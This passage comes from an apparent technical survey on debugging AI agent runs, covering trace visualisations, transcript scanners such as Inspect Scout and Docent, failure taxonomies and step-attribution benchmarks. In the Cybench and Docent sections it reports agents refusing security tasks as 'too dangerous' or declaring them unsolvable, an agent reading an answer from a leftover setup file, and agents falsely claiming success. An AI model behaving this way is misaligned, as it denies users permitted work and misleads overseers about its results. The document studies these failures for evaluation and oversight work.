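| TraceView | 5 researchers tried the tool | None | Median of 5 out of 5 for "more efficient than raw logs" |

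Agent ATO and AgentTrails have no user studies so far, only worked examples.

The AgentGUI experiment is the best controlled. Half of the participants used the new interface first and half used the older one first, and nobody saw the same run twice. The gain in speed is fairly convincing for such a small group. The gain in accuracy is less convincing, because one score of 50% pulled down the average for the older interface, which would otherwise be about 84%.

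Graphectory Viewer's improvement is much larger, but the test favoured the tool. Everyone used the plain command-line viewer first, so they had already practised before using the new one. The tasks also involved finding features such as a tool result longer than 20,000 characters or a command repeated at least 20 times. These are easy to spot in a good picture, but a few lines of code would find them faster. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both the fixed order and the choice of tasks.

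The Atlas ratings show that people felt they understood the runs better, but Suh and colleagues did not test whether they did. The older interface gave access to the same record, including the abandoned paths, so the difference came from the layout. Six of the participants went on to use Atlas for about a week. One of them had thought from the agent's summary that an experiment had worked, then saw from the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset. This is only one case, but a debugger needs to catch silent failures of this kind.

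Only Epperson and colleagues asked people to explain why a run failed, which is harder than looking something up in it. Their participants had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before changing anything. The full tool did not improve their descriptions of the errors, though most preferred it. In the steering test, some participants couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents might have behaved differently on a rerun anyway. On present evidence, visualisations probably help people navigate a run, but nobody has shown that they help people find the cause of a failure.

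### Older pictures of policies

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a similar problem earlier with agents that learned to play video games. These agents chose joystick movements from the pixels on the screen and produced no explanations for their choices.

One approach was the saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that an action is sensitive to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the agent's scores for its possible actions changed. If u(x) is the list of scores for the original screen x, and x′ is the screen with one patch blurred, the saliency of that patch is

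S = ½ ‖u(x) − u(x′)‖².

Repeating this across the screen gives a map, which they laid over the game in colour. They made a separate map for the agent's estimate of how well the game was going. The two are easy to confuse in some agents. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that many agents produce a single set of numbers that reflects both the value of the situation and the value of each action. In such an agent, a bright patch may show only that something on the screen is good or bad for the agent, whatever it does next.

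Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) concluded in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. In the game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel through the wall, which could suggest that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. The researchers tested such explanations by changing the game. When they moved the tunnel to the mirror-image position, the highlighted area did not reliably follow it, though it should have if the agent had learned about tunnels in general. They also reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute.

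HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, picks out the most important moments from many hours of play. It uses Q(s, a), the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. The importance of a situation is

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and the worst available action. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the procedure, the program watches the agent play and keeps a fixed number of short clips. When a situation comes up that is more important than the least important one in the collection, the program swaps them, and it includes the moments before and after. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the collection, so the clips don't all show the same event.

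Amir and Amir showed people clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people were more accurate at judging which agents were better when they saw these clips than when they saw other summaries. But a large gap between actions does not always mark an instructive moment. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a small version of Pacman, where the formula picks out positions right next to the food. Moving away from the food would be a bad mistake there, but hardly any player would need advice to avoid it.

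### From pixels to text

Both ideas can be adapted to agents that read text, though each needs changes. For saliency, an engineer can remove part i of the history, such as one line of the search results, and compute

Sᵢ = log π(a | h) − log π(a | h without part i),

the change in the log-probability of the action that the agent took. If the vendor doesn't provide probabilities, the engineer has to estimate them by running the step many times. Repetition causes another difficulty. If a date appears twice in the history, removing either copy may change nothing, so both look unimportant.

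Atrey and colleagues' warning applies to text as well. Suppose the agent opens page 112 with probability 0.8, and removing both dates from the search results does not change that probability. The agent may be ignoring dates and taking the first result, but it could also be misreading the dates when they are present and taking the first result only when they are missing. Swapping the order of the results, with the dates left in, would distinguish these explanations. An agent that goes by position would open page 340, while one that misreads the dates would still open page 112.

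HIGHLIGHTS is harder to adapt because a language model can write almost any action at any step, whereas a game has only a few joystick movements. For the refund agent, one could replace Q with the chance of ending with the correct refund. The aim would be to make steps 3 and 9 stand out, since a wrong choice there greatly reduces that chance. But the worst possible action has a value near zero at nearly every step. At step 6, for example, the agent could refund $240 straight away instead of checking the payment method. The formula therefore no longer separates important steps from routine ones. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead, but in text the second-best action is often the best one in slightly different words, so this gap is often small.

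A more workable version would compare only actions that the agent is likely to take. An engineer could sample five actions at each step, group equivalent ones and estimate the chance of success after each distinct action from 20 continuations. An 11-step run would need up to 1,100 continuations, so this is practical only for important failures.

### How a picture can mislead

Every visualisation uses categories that somebody chose, and it hides any fault that falls within a single category. For example, the refund timeline labels both opening the old policy and opening the new one as "Read". Agent ATO assigns its tags by matching commands, and Kawamoto and colleagues have not yet measured how often the tags are right. Visual features can also mislead. Graphectory Viewer draws larger arrowheads for longer thoughts, but Jyu and colleagues found that length is a poor guide to the difficulty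 of the reasoning, because long thoughts sometimes came before trivial actions and short ones before complicated commands. When TraceView's five users were asked whether they could interpret its graph without guessing, their answers ranged from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale.

The labels may also come from the agent under investigation, as in Atlas, where the agent writes the entries for deferred and ruled-out paths. At some stages, it is instructed to list two or three deferred paths unless only one path was plausible. Runs in the study averaged 22 deferred options, and it is hard to know how many of these the agent had weighed and how many it made up to fill the list. The same doubt applies to its reasons for ruling out a path. Suh and colleagues warn more generally that views generated by a model can move the obscurity from the run to the view itself. One of their participants could not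 tell why Atlas had grouped certain papers together.

Readers of a timeline can also mistake order for cause. The agent runs a check at step 8, just before paying the refund, so someone might start there, five steps too late. A dataflow graph reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Any earlier result in the model's input at step 9 could have influenced the refund, but the graph shows only the links that left a trace in the text. An arrow in the graph doesn't prove influence either. If the agent tended to refund the full price whatever the policy said, the graph would still show page 112 leading to the refund, but correcting the help pages would not stop the overpayments.

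## Searching thousands of transcripts for recurring faults

Timelines and graphs help an engineer examine one run or a few. But suppose the online shop has 10,000 transcripts of returns and wants to know how often its agent applies an outdated policy. Its engineers don't have time to read them all, so they need a scanner, a function that takes a transcript and outputs a result such as "outdated policy: yes, at step 3".

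*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a scanner and check that it works. The paper is joint work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart CAISI and other organisations that evaluate AI systems. Its examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, Scout can also analyse transcripts from other tools, such as LangSmith and Claude Code.

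### From a question to a scanner

Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string. They began by asking whether anything had made the scores invalid. To answer this broad question, they needed to know the tools, prompts, limits and scoring rules used in the runs.

Then they removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that the models had equal numbers of runs on each test, and put 1,247 transcripts from four models into a database. Incomplete runs are worth looking at before they are deleted, because if a scaffold error ends some refund runs after one model call, this filter removes the evidence of that error.

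The third step is to read some transcripts by hand. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a random sample, along with runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results. In a long run, reading five turns on either side of an interesting event may be enough.

If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, a random sample of n runs contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in 1% of runs, that is about 40% with 50 transcripts and 95% with 300. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 3,211 failed runs, labelled with 26 detailed kinds of failure in 11 broader groups. Random samples of 50 runs covered all 11 groups but only 81% of the detailed kinds, and samples of 500 covered 95% of the detailed kinds. These runs were already labelled, however,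 and someone reading 50 unlabelled runs may not recognise the faults in them.

Reading transcripts also helps with the fourth step, turning the broad question into an observable signal. The Cybench scores were unexpectedly low, and in some transcripts the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the question became whether agents were refusing the tasks. For the shop, "Why does the agent overpay?" could become "Did the agent pay a refund after opening a policy page older than another page in its search results?" With a complete log, ordinary code can answer this with little computation and gives the same answer every time. But it would wrongly flag an agent that opened the old page, noticed the date and switched to the new one.

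The fifth step is to write the scanner. Dubois and colleagues first searched for the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which missed refusals in other words. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). In early trials the scanner sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they made the instructions clearer. A similar prompt for the refund agent might be:

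```
Grade the finished conversation below. Do not continue it.
Which returns policy did the agent apply?

A reviewer can label each transcript by which policy the agent applied. The label is CURRENT if the agent applied the newest policy in its search results, even if it opened the old page first. It is OUTDATED if the agent applied an older policy although a newer one was in its search results, and NOT SHOWN if it applied an older policy and the results contained no newer one. If none of these fits, the reviewer chooses OTHER and describes what happened.

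First explain your answer and quote the steps that support it.
Then give the label.
```

The label NOT SHOWN keeps faults in the search tool or the scaffold apart from faults in the model. The second sentence under OUTDATED separates two categories that a scanner could easily confuse. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses the same technique in a scanner built with Scout. OTHER can reveal faults that nobody expected. Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, and the quotations let a person check a label quickly. *Transect* (2026), another tool built on Scout, links the labels in its reports to the original turns for the same reason.

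Scanners also tend to miss details in the middle of long transcripts. Splitting the transcript helps, but the evidence about the refund is spread over steps 2, 3 and 9, so a scanner that reads one part at a time might never process it all together. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the advice on scanners comes from informal experience and still needs systematic testing.

### Validation and the true rate of a fault

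The sixth step is to compare the scanner's labels with human labels, ideally made without seeing the scanner's answers. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really have the fault. Recall is the share of runs with the fault that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On 400 Cybench transcripts, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. One researcher labelled the transcripts, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

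In the comparison, the researchers also found agents that gave up, claiming that a challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of "indirect refusal" and compared the new scanner with the same validation set. A fresh sample would have been a stricter test, since they had changed the definition after seeing that set. The new definition could also hide broken tasks, because agents are sometimes right that a challenge is unsolvable.

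A scanner's raw count can be well off even when most of its flags are correct. Suppose the shop's scanner flags 12% of the 10,000 transcripts, and validation gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Of the 1,200 flagged runs, 900 have the fault. Those 900 are 60% of all the runs with the fault, so there are 1,500 altogether:

prevalence = share flagged × precision / recall = 0.12 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 15%.

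| | Has the fault | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 8,200 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

To estimate precision, the engineers only have to label some of the flagged runs. Estimating recall is harder because the 600 missed cases are scattered among 8,800 unflagged runs, so people also have to read a random sample of those. A sample of 100 would contain about seven missed cases, which is too few for a useful estimate because the 95% interval for recall would run from about 0.47 to 0.84. A sample of 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 0.55 and 0.66, before allowing for uncertainty about precision.

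A common mistake is to label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs and then calculate recall directly from the labelled set. With 500 of each, about 375 flagged runs and 34 unflagged ones would have the fault, giving a recall of 375/409, or 0.92. This is much too high, because flagged runs make up half of the labelled set but only 12% of the collection. Each labelled flagged run represents 2.4 runs in the collection, and each unflagged one represents 17.6. Weighting them accordingly gives 900 faulty runs found and about 600 missed, for a recall of 0.60.

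Random sampling can easily miss rare faults. If people read n random unflagged runs and find no missed cases, they can rule out only a miss rate above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean transcripts, there could still be up to about 88 missed cases among the 8,800. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people read what it flags. To find cheating by web search, for example, the scanner could flag all internet use. The shop could flag every run whose search results contained two versions of the policy and draw most of its sample from those. It would still need a small sample of the remaining runs to check for cases the broad scanner missed.

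The last of the seven steps is to use the results, either to fix individual problems or to study patterns across runs. CAISI, for example, has used transcript analysis to find cases of cheating in its own evaluations, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. Any rate needs a clear denominator. In Advani's customer-service data, agents falsely claimed success in 36% of failed runs, which is only about 6% of all runs. (Detecting such a failure in a single transcript is a problem for the next section.)

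### Docent and the missing packages

The research organisation Transluce makes a tool called Docent that combines database queries with reading by a language model. A user describes an investigation, and a coding agent writes an analysis plan for it, which is a short program that the user can inspect. Transluce's documentation describes two kinds of executable step. A query step selects, groups or counts records and always gives the same result on the same data. A reading step puts each row of a query's result into a prompt and sends it to a language model. For the refunds, a plan might be:

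1. Query: select the runs that paid a refund more than 30 days after delivery.
2. Reading: for each run, ask which policy the agent applied and why. This takes one model call per run.
3. Query: collect the explanations from runs that applied an outdated policy into one list.
4. Reading: group the explanations by apparent reason, in a single model call.

If the user adds a fifth step and reruns the plan, Docent reuses the stored results of the first four. Users can also require their approval before any reading step runs. The plan lets an engineer trace a conclusion back to the transcripts, but each step can cite only the text it received directly. Step 4 receives explanations, not transcripts, so if step 2 misread a run, the grouping would include the error and nothing at step 4 would reveal it.

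Some groups, such as "applied the wrong policy", are too broad for an engineer to know what to change. Transluce suggests dividing groups repeatedly until they are specific, such as "opened the first search result without comparing dates". To measure how common a behaviour is, a user writes a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a run shows it. People label some runs, and the user refines the rubric until a judge can apply it reliably to the whole collection. The resulting count needs the same correction for precision and recall as any other scanner's.

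Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, used an early version of the tool to investigate GPT-4o's score on InterCode, a benchmark of pre-university security puzzles in which an agent looks for a string hidden in a file system. With five runs on each of 79 tasks, GPT-4o solved 68.6%. The score alone doesn't show whether the other tasks were too hard for it.

The researchers asked Docent to group the reasons why the agent got stuck. Many involved missing tools, so the researchers asked for a second grouping, by the type of tool the agent had tried to use. They then switched on network access and installed eight command-line programs and six Python packages. The programs included `exiftool`, which reads information stored inside image files, and `tshark`, which analyses network traffic. The success rate rose to 78%, an increase of about 37 successes in 395 runs.

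Eleven tasks still failed all five times. The researchers went through these by hand and found that four were broken:

- One had an incorrect answer key.
- Two required the agent to look at an image, which the scaffold did not allow.
- One asked who owned a certain internet address, and the owner had changed since someone wrote the task.

The agent solved five of the remaining seven after small interventions, such as a reminder to look at a file called "hidden". It failed the other two despite several hints.

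The rerun is much better evidence than the groups alone, because the model and tasks stayed the same and a gain of this size is unlikely to be chance. It shows that the setup had been lowering the score. But Meng and colleagues made all the changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from network access and how much from any one package. The hints are weaker evidence, because the researchers tried them only on tasks the agent had always failed, and some hints gave away part of the solution. The researchers also warn that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* version of the benchmark now includes additional packages.

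Searching successful runs can be useful too. Meng and colleagues searched Cybench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for unintended shortcuts and found a run in which the agent had read the answer from a setup file left in its environment. When they removed the answer from the file, the agent failed in ten further attempts.

### Comparing failure taxonomies

Docent's groups describe one collection of runs. A failure taxonomy is a fixed list of categories, so researchers can use it to compare collections. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy for teams of agents. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) presents a taxonomy of the same name for agents in tasks with many steps or many turns of conversation.

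| | MAST | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 150 for building the categories; a dataset of over 1,600 labelled runs | About 10,000 |
| Systems | Seven frameworks for teams of agents | Seven models on four benchmarks |
| Main categories | System design; misalignment between agents; verification of the task | Action and planning; monitoring; evaluating the outcome |
| Finer detail | 14 failure modes | Skills the agent lacks, such as tracking the state or following policy |

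For MAST, Cemri and colleagues built the categories from the transcripts themselves, and human annotators reached an agreement of κ = 0.88. This measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters for automatic labelling. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 for MAST's language-model annotator compared with experts. These figures imply that chance would produce about 74% agreement, probably because most failure modes are absent from most runs. When *Ask Your Advisor* used MAST on its own failed runs, labels for the main failure mode agreed exactly in 87.5% of the cases checked. The abstract of TRACE reports that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, but gives no agreement score or frequencies.

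*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents, one of MAST's main categories. The others, system design and verification, account for about two-thirds. Common individual modes include disobeying the task specification (11.8%), incorrect verification (9.1%) and drifting away from the task (7.4%).

These frequencies may not carry over to other systems. Several of MAST's failure modes require agents to communicate, so they can't occur in an agent that works alone. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that three modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Detailed labels are less reliable than broad ones. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language-model judges given identical inputs disagreed about detailed categories, though those inputs were only the final response and the correct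 answer.

Researchers keep producing new taxonomies of agent failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) synthesises 27 papers on the subject, and *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives categories from 115 failed runs for diagnosing single transcripts. Developers will probably find an existing taxonomy most useful as a checklist while reading the first sample. Under MAST, the refund run could count as disobeying the task specification or as incorrect verification, but a developer couldn't tell from either label whether the scaffold had cut the dates off the search results.

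### From a category to a fix

Successful runs are worth scanning too, because a fault found in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Suppose a scanner finds that in 60% of the shop's overpayments, the agent never rechecked the policy before paying. If the agent also skipped the check in 60% of correct refunds, skipping it doesn't distinguish the failures, and the finding alone doesn't justify requiring a check.

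Even a real difference between failed and successful runs can point the wrong way. Agents' failed runs are often longer than their successful ones, which might suggest a lower step limit. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which this relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the task. Invented figures show how that can happen:

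| | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All tasks | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs do worse overall only because most of them are attempts at hard tasks. On tasks of equal difficulty, long runs do better than short ones, so lowering the step limit would probably make results worse.

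David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, automate the comparison of passing and failing runs and write the fix as well. Their program works in five stages:

1. It combines many traces into one graph, a technique called process mining. Model calls that share a system prompt become one node, and arrows show which node followed which.
2. At each node, a language model breaks the outputs into parts, such as an action, its object, a condition and a reason. The program clusters similar phrases into features.
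3. Each output becomes a row of ones and zeros showing which features it contains, labelled with whether the run passed.
4. A decision tree finds the features that best separate passing rows from failing ones.
5. A language model turns the tree's rules into extra instructions for that node's prompt.

If nobody has marked the runs as passes or failures, the program can instead use many runs of the same task. It clusters the outputs by meaning, and a person or a model then decides which cluster is desirable.

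The tree chooses features by Gini impurity, G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of rows that passed. G is 0 if all the rows have the same outcome and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. Suppose half of 100 refund runs pass, and the phrase "the first result" appears in 50 of them. If 10 of those 50 pass, along with 40 of the other 50, splitting on the phrase reduces G from 0.5 to 0.32. (This tree predicts whether a run passes, whereas the trees in a later section imitate the agent's choices.)

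The added instructions raised the success rate by an average of 12.4 percentage points across four benchmarks and three budgets. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web searches, the success rate rose from 70% to between 75% and 79%. The gain was smaller on HoVer, which tests whether an agent retrieves the right documents, and one of the other methods for improving prompts did better there.

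The trees probably had not found the causes of the failures, though. When David and colleagues used only the trees that predicted the outcomes of unseen runs reasonably well (a cross-validated F1 of at least 0.6), scores were on average 5.9 points lower than when they used every tree. When they withheld the trees' findings from the model that wrote the instructions, the average score fell by only 2.4 points, and the score on one benchmark rose. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a capable model reading examples and writing sensible advice.

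David and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also put an instruction in the wrong place when a node looks faulty only because of an earlier fault. In the refund run, the program might add a warning about amounts at step 9 and leave the choice of policy page at step 3 unchanged. A fault that occurs in every run gives the tree nothing to compare, so the program needs a separate check for such faults.

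Sensible advice can make an agent perform worse. As a control, David and colleagues had a language model read 20 failed runs and 10 successful ones and rewrite the prompt once. The rewrites raised the success rate on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 44% to between 51% and 54%. On HotpotQA, where the agent combines facts from several documents, one rewrite lowered the success rate from 41% to 21%.

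## Judging from the transcript whether a run failed and at which step

An engineer debugging a single run wants to know whether it failed and, if so, at which step. The shop can't learn what went wrong in one run by counting overpayments across 10,000 transcripts. Researchers have mostly worked on finding the step in runs that a checker has already marked as failed.

### Who&When and three ways of asking a judge

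*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task that most later work uses. A judge receives the log of a failed run by a team of agents and has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents attempting questions from two research benchmarks. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled the team for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and have 5 to 130 steps.

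Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs and judging what correcting a step would have done. Nobody corrected a step and reran the agents to check. The labelling took the experts about 84 hours in total. They were unsure of roughly 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a judge for the step:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names a step.
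- Step by step: the judge reads the log one step at a time and says whether each new step contains a mistake. The first "yes" is its answer.
- Binary search: the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and so on until one step remains.

Each method has a weakness on the refund run. A judge that reads the whole transcript at once has to pick out two dates from a long text. A judge that goes step by step sees the dates just before the agent's choice at step 3, but it would stop too early if it flagged something harmless at step 1 or 2. Binary search needs about four questions for 11 steps, but if the judge places the mistake in steps 7 to 11 because of the $240 payment, the search cannot return to step 3.

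With GPT-4o as the judge, the shares of correctly named steps were low:

| Way of asking | Program-built teams, judge given the correct answer | Program-built teams, no answer | Magentic-One, judge given the correct answer | Magentic-One, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

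Reading the log all at once was better than going step by step for finding roughly where a run failed. On the Magentic-One runs, it came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34%, and used about a fifth as many tokens. It was also best at identifying the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 51% to 55%.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retested the three methods with three newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max), alongside their own method, DeFA, and others. They pooled all 184 runs. The GPT-4o column below pools the older results in the same way, and its ranges cover all judges, whether or not they were shown the correct answer.

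| Method | GPT-4o | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10% | 15–18% |
| Step by step | 13–20% | 22–27% |
| Binary search | 14–19% | 32–38% |
| AgentRx | – | 36–40% |
| DeFA | – | 49–53% |

The choice of method now matters more than the choice among these models. In Deng and colleagues' tests, switching models changes any method's score by about seven points at most, while the best and worst methods are more than 30 points apart. The best combination, DeFA with GLM-5.2, still misses the labelled step in 47% of the runs.

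### Checking each step against written rules

AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built, collects evidence before it asks a judge for a verdict. As Microsoft describes it, the program works in four stages:

1. It converts the log into a standard format.
2. It generates constraints from the tools' definitions and the organisation's rules. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and a check that the program can run.
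3. It goes through the run step by step, evaluates every constraint whose guard holds, and records each violation with the evidence for it.
4. A judge reads this record and names the critical failure step, defined as the first error from which the run could not recover, and one of nine categories of cause.

For the refund agent, two constraints might be:

```
A   guard   the agent opens a policy page, and its search results
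            list more than one version of that policy
    check   the page it opens is the newest version

B   guard   the agent calls the refund tool, and the shop delivered
            the order more than 30 days ago
    check   the refund is at most half the price
```

On the overpaid order, the record would contain two violations:

| Step | Constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | Opened page 112 (March 2024), although page 340 (May 2026) was in the results |
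| 9 | B | Refunded $240 on an order where half the price is $120 |

The judge still has to choose between the two violations. The answer is step 9, the irreversible payment, under AgentRx's definition, but probably step 3 under the Who&When definition. An engineer can quickly confirm both violations by reading the two lines, without having to trust the judge's choice.

Constraints can also mislead. Constraint A flags an agent that opens both pages to compare them, even though this is good practice. Constraint B depends on the document it was generated from. If the program that generated it had read page 112, the constraint would have allowed full refunds for 60 days, and the $240 payment would have passed. If no constraint covers a fault, the record contains nothing about it.

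AgentRx was more accurate than simpler prompts on 115 failed runs from customer service, incident management and web tasks, by 23.6 percentage points for locating the failed step and 22.9 points for naming the cause. A version of the paper with 170 runs in 11 settings reports an average gain of 75% for locating the step, presumably a relative gain. The advantage was smaller when Deng and colleagues ran AgentRx on Who&When, where it beat binary search by one to seven points. The research questions in Who&When come with few written rules, so AgentRx's constraints probably had less to check than in customer service tasks.

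### Tracing an error back to its source

When an agent issues a wrong refund at step 9, the error seems to start there even if the agent was only applying a faulty rule it adopted at step 3. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to separate steps that introduce an error from steps that pass it on.

Their program first has a language model describe what a good run should involve. The model receives the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. Later steps can be consistent with one another but wrong because of an early error, and a model that read them might accept the same false assumption. The program then summarises the run at three levels of detail and collects the steps that depart from the expectation or whose reasoning, action and result don't fit together.

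Next, the model labels the link between each earlier suspicious step and each later one. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may lead nowhere. In the refund run, the payment at step 9 builds on the page from step 3, so the blame moves back to step 3. It stays there because the search at step 2 returned both versions correctly. If the agent had opened page 340 at step 5 and switched to its rule, the link would count as a correction, and step 3 would no longer be blamed.

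Finally, the model judges whether correcting each of up to three remaining candidates would have produced the right answer. It picks the earliest that passes and compares it with its neighbours. No agent runs during this check, so the model only estimates what a correction would do. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects to this practice in general, arguing that someone reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

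FALAT's best results were 46.0% on the program-built teams and 29.1% on Magentic-One, each with a different model. When Rafi and colleagues removed the link labels, accuracy on the program-built teams fell from 42.0% to 37.3%, a difference of about six runs. Removing the three levels of summary lowered it to 31.7%. Organising a long log seems to have helped at least as much as tracing dependencies. FALAT summarises the log in separate windows, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss links between distant steps.

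DeFA relies more heavily on dependencies and builds two graphs. The first links steps that pass information to one another. Some of these links follow fixed patterns, such as a tool request leading to its result, and a model infers the rest from the text. The second graph keeps the links through which a suspected error could have spread, and adds suspect steps that the first search missed. A judge then uses this graph and the text to pick the decisive step.

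Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many films two box-office rankings have in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table. At step 16, another used it to compare the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The graph connects the three steps, and comparing step 16 with the table shows that the agent had the information but misused it. DeFA's output was step 16, which matches the human label.

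DeFA's diagnoses also helped improve an agent. Trace2Skill is a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Adding DeFA's diagnoses raised the agent's accuracy on test tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points over Trace2Skill alone. For a developer, this result is more persuasive than agreement with human labels, because it shows that the agent improved.

### Training on altered runs, and what the labels give away

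Labelling failures by hand is slow, so some researchers create failures whose cause they already know. *AgenTracer* (2025) takes successful runs, inserts a fault at a chosen step and keeps the runs that then fail. For runs that failed on their own, it tries corrections to find the decisive step. This produced more than 2,000 labelled steps, and the researchers used them to train an 8-billion-parameter tracer by reinforcement learning. According to figures Rafi and colleagues collected, the tracer identified the right step in 37.3% of runs by program-built teams and 20.7% of runs by Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, given the whole log but no special training, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. A small trained model can therefore match a much larger general one, and is probably much cheaper to run.

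According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its builders inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the errors that made the run fail. On 300 text runs from this collection, DeFA found the faulty step 76% to 80% of the time. The simpler method of reading the whole log at once found it 68% to 72% of the time, about four times as often as on the original Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because methods already score close to the maximum on them.

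*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found strong evidence that judges do well on inserted errors because these errors are easier to spot. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It scores each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it can't check a claim against an earlier observation. In 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the classifier picked the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 picked it in 58.8% of runs despite seeing the whole run. In 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, the classifier found 95.2% of the faulty steps from the reasoning text.

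In 310 of ALFAgent's 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, because the program that resumed the run didn't produce any. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore identified the error correctly 99.7% of the time.

Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error but left the error unchanged, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one that had learned to detect where the reasoning stops.

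A second dataset, AFTraj, mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural failures. A classifier that reads only the current turn and GPT-4.1 both got 82 of the 163 right, but on different runs:

| Kind of failure | Classifier reading one turn | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 66% | 48% |
| Natural | 20% | 55% |

GPT-4.1 would be the better choice for the shop, because all of the shop's failures are natural, even though the overall scores are equal. The kind of task may explain part of this difference, since every coding failure in AFTraj has an inserted error.

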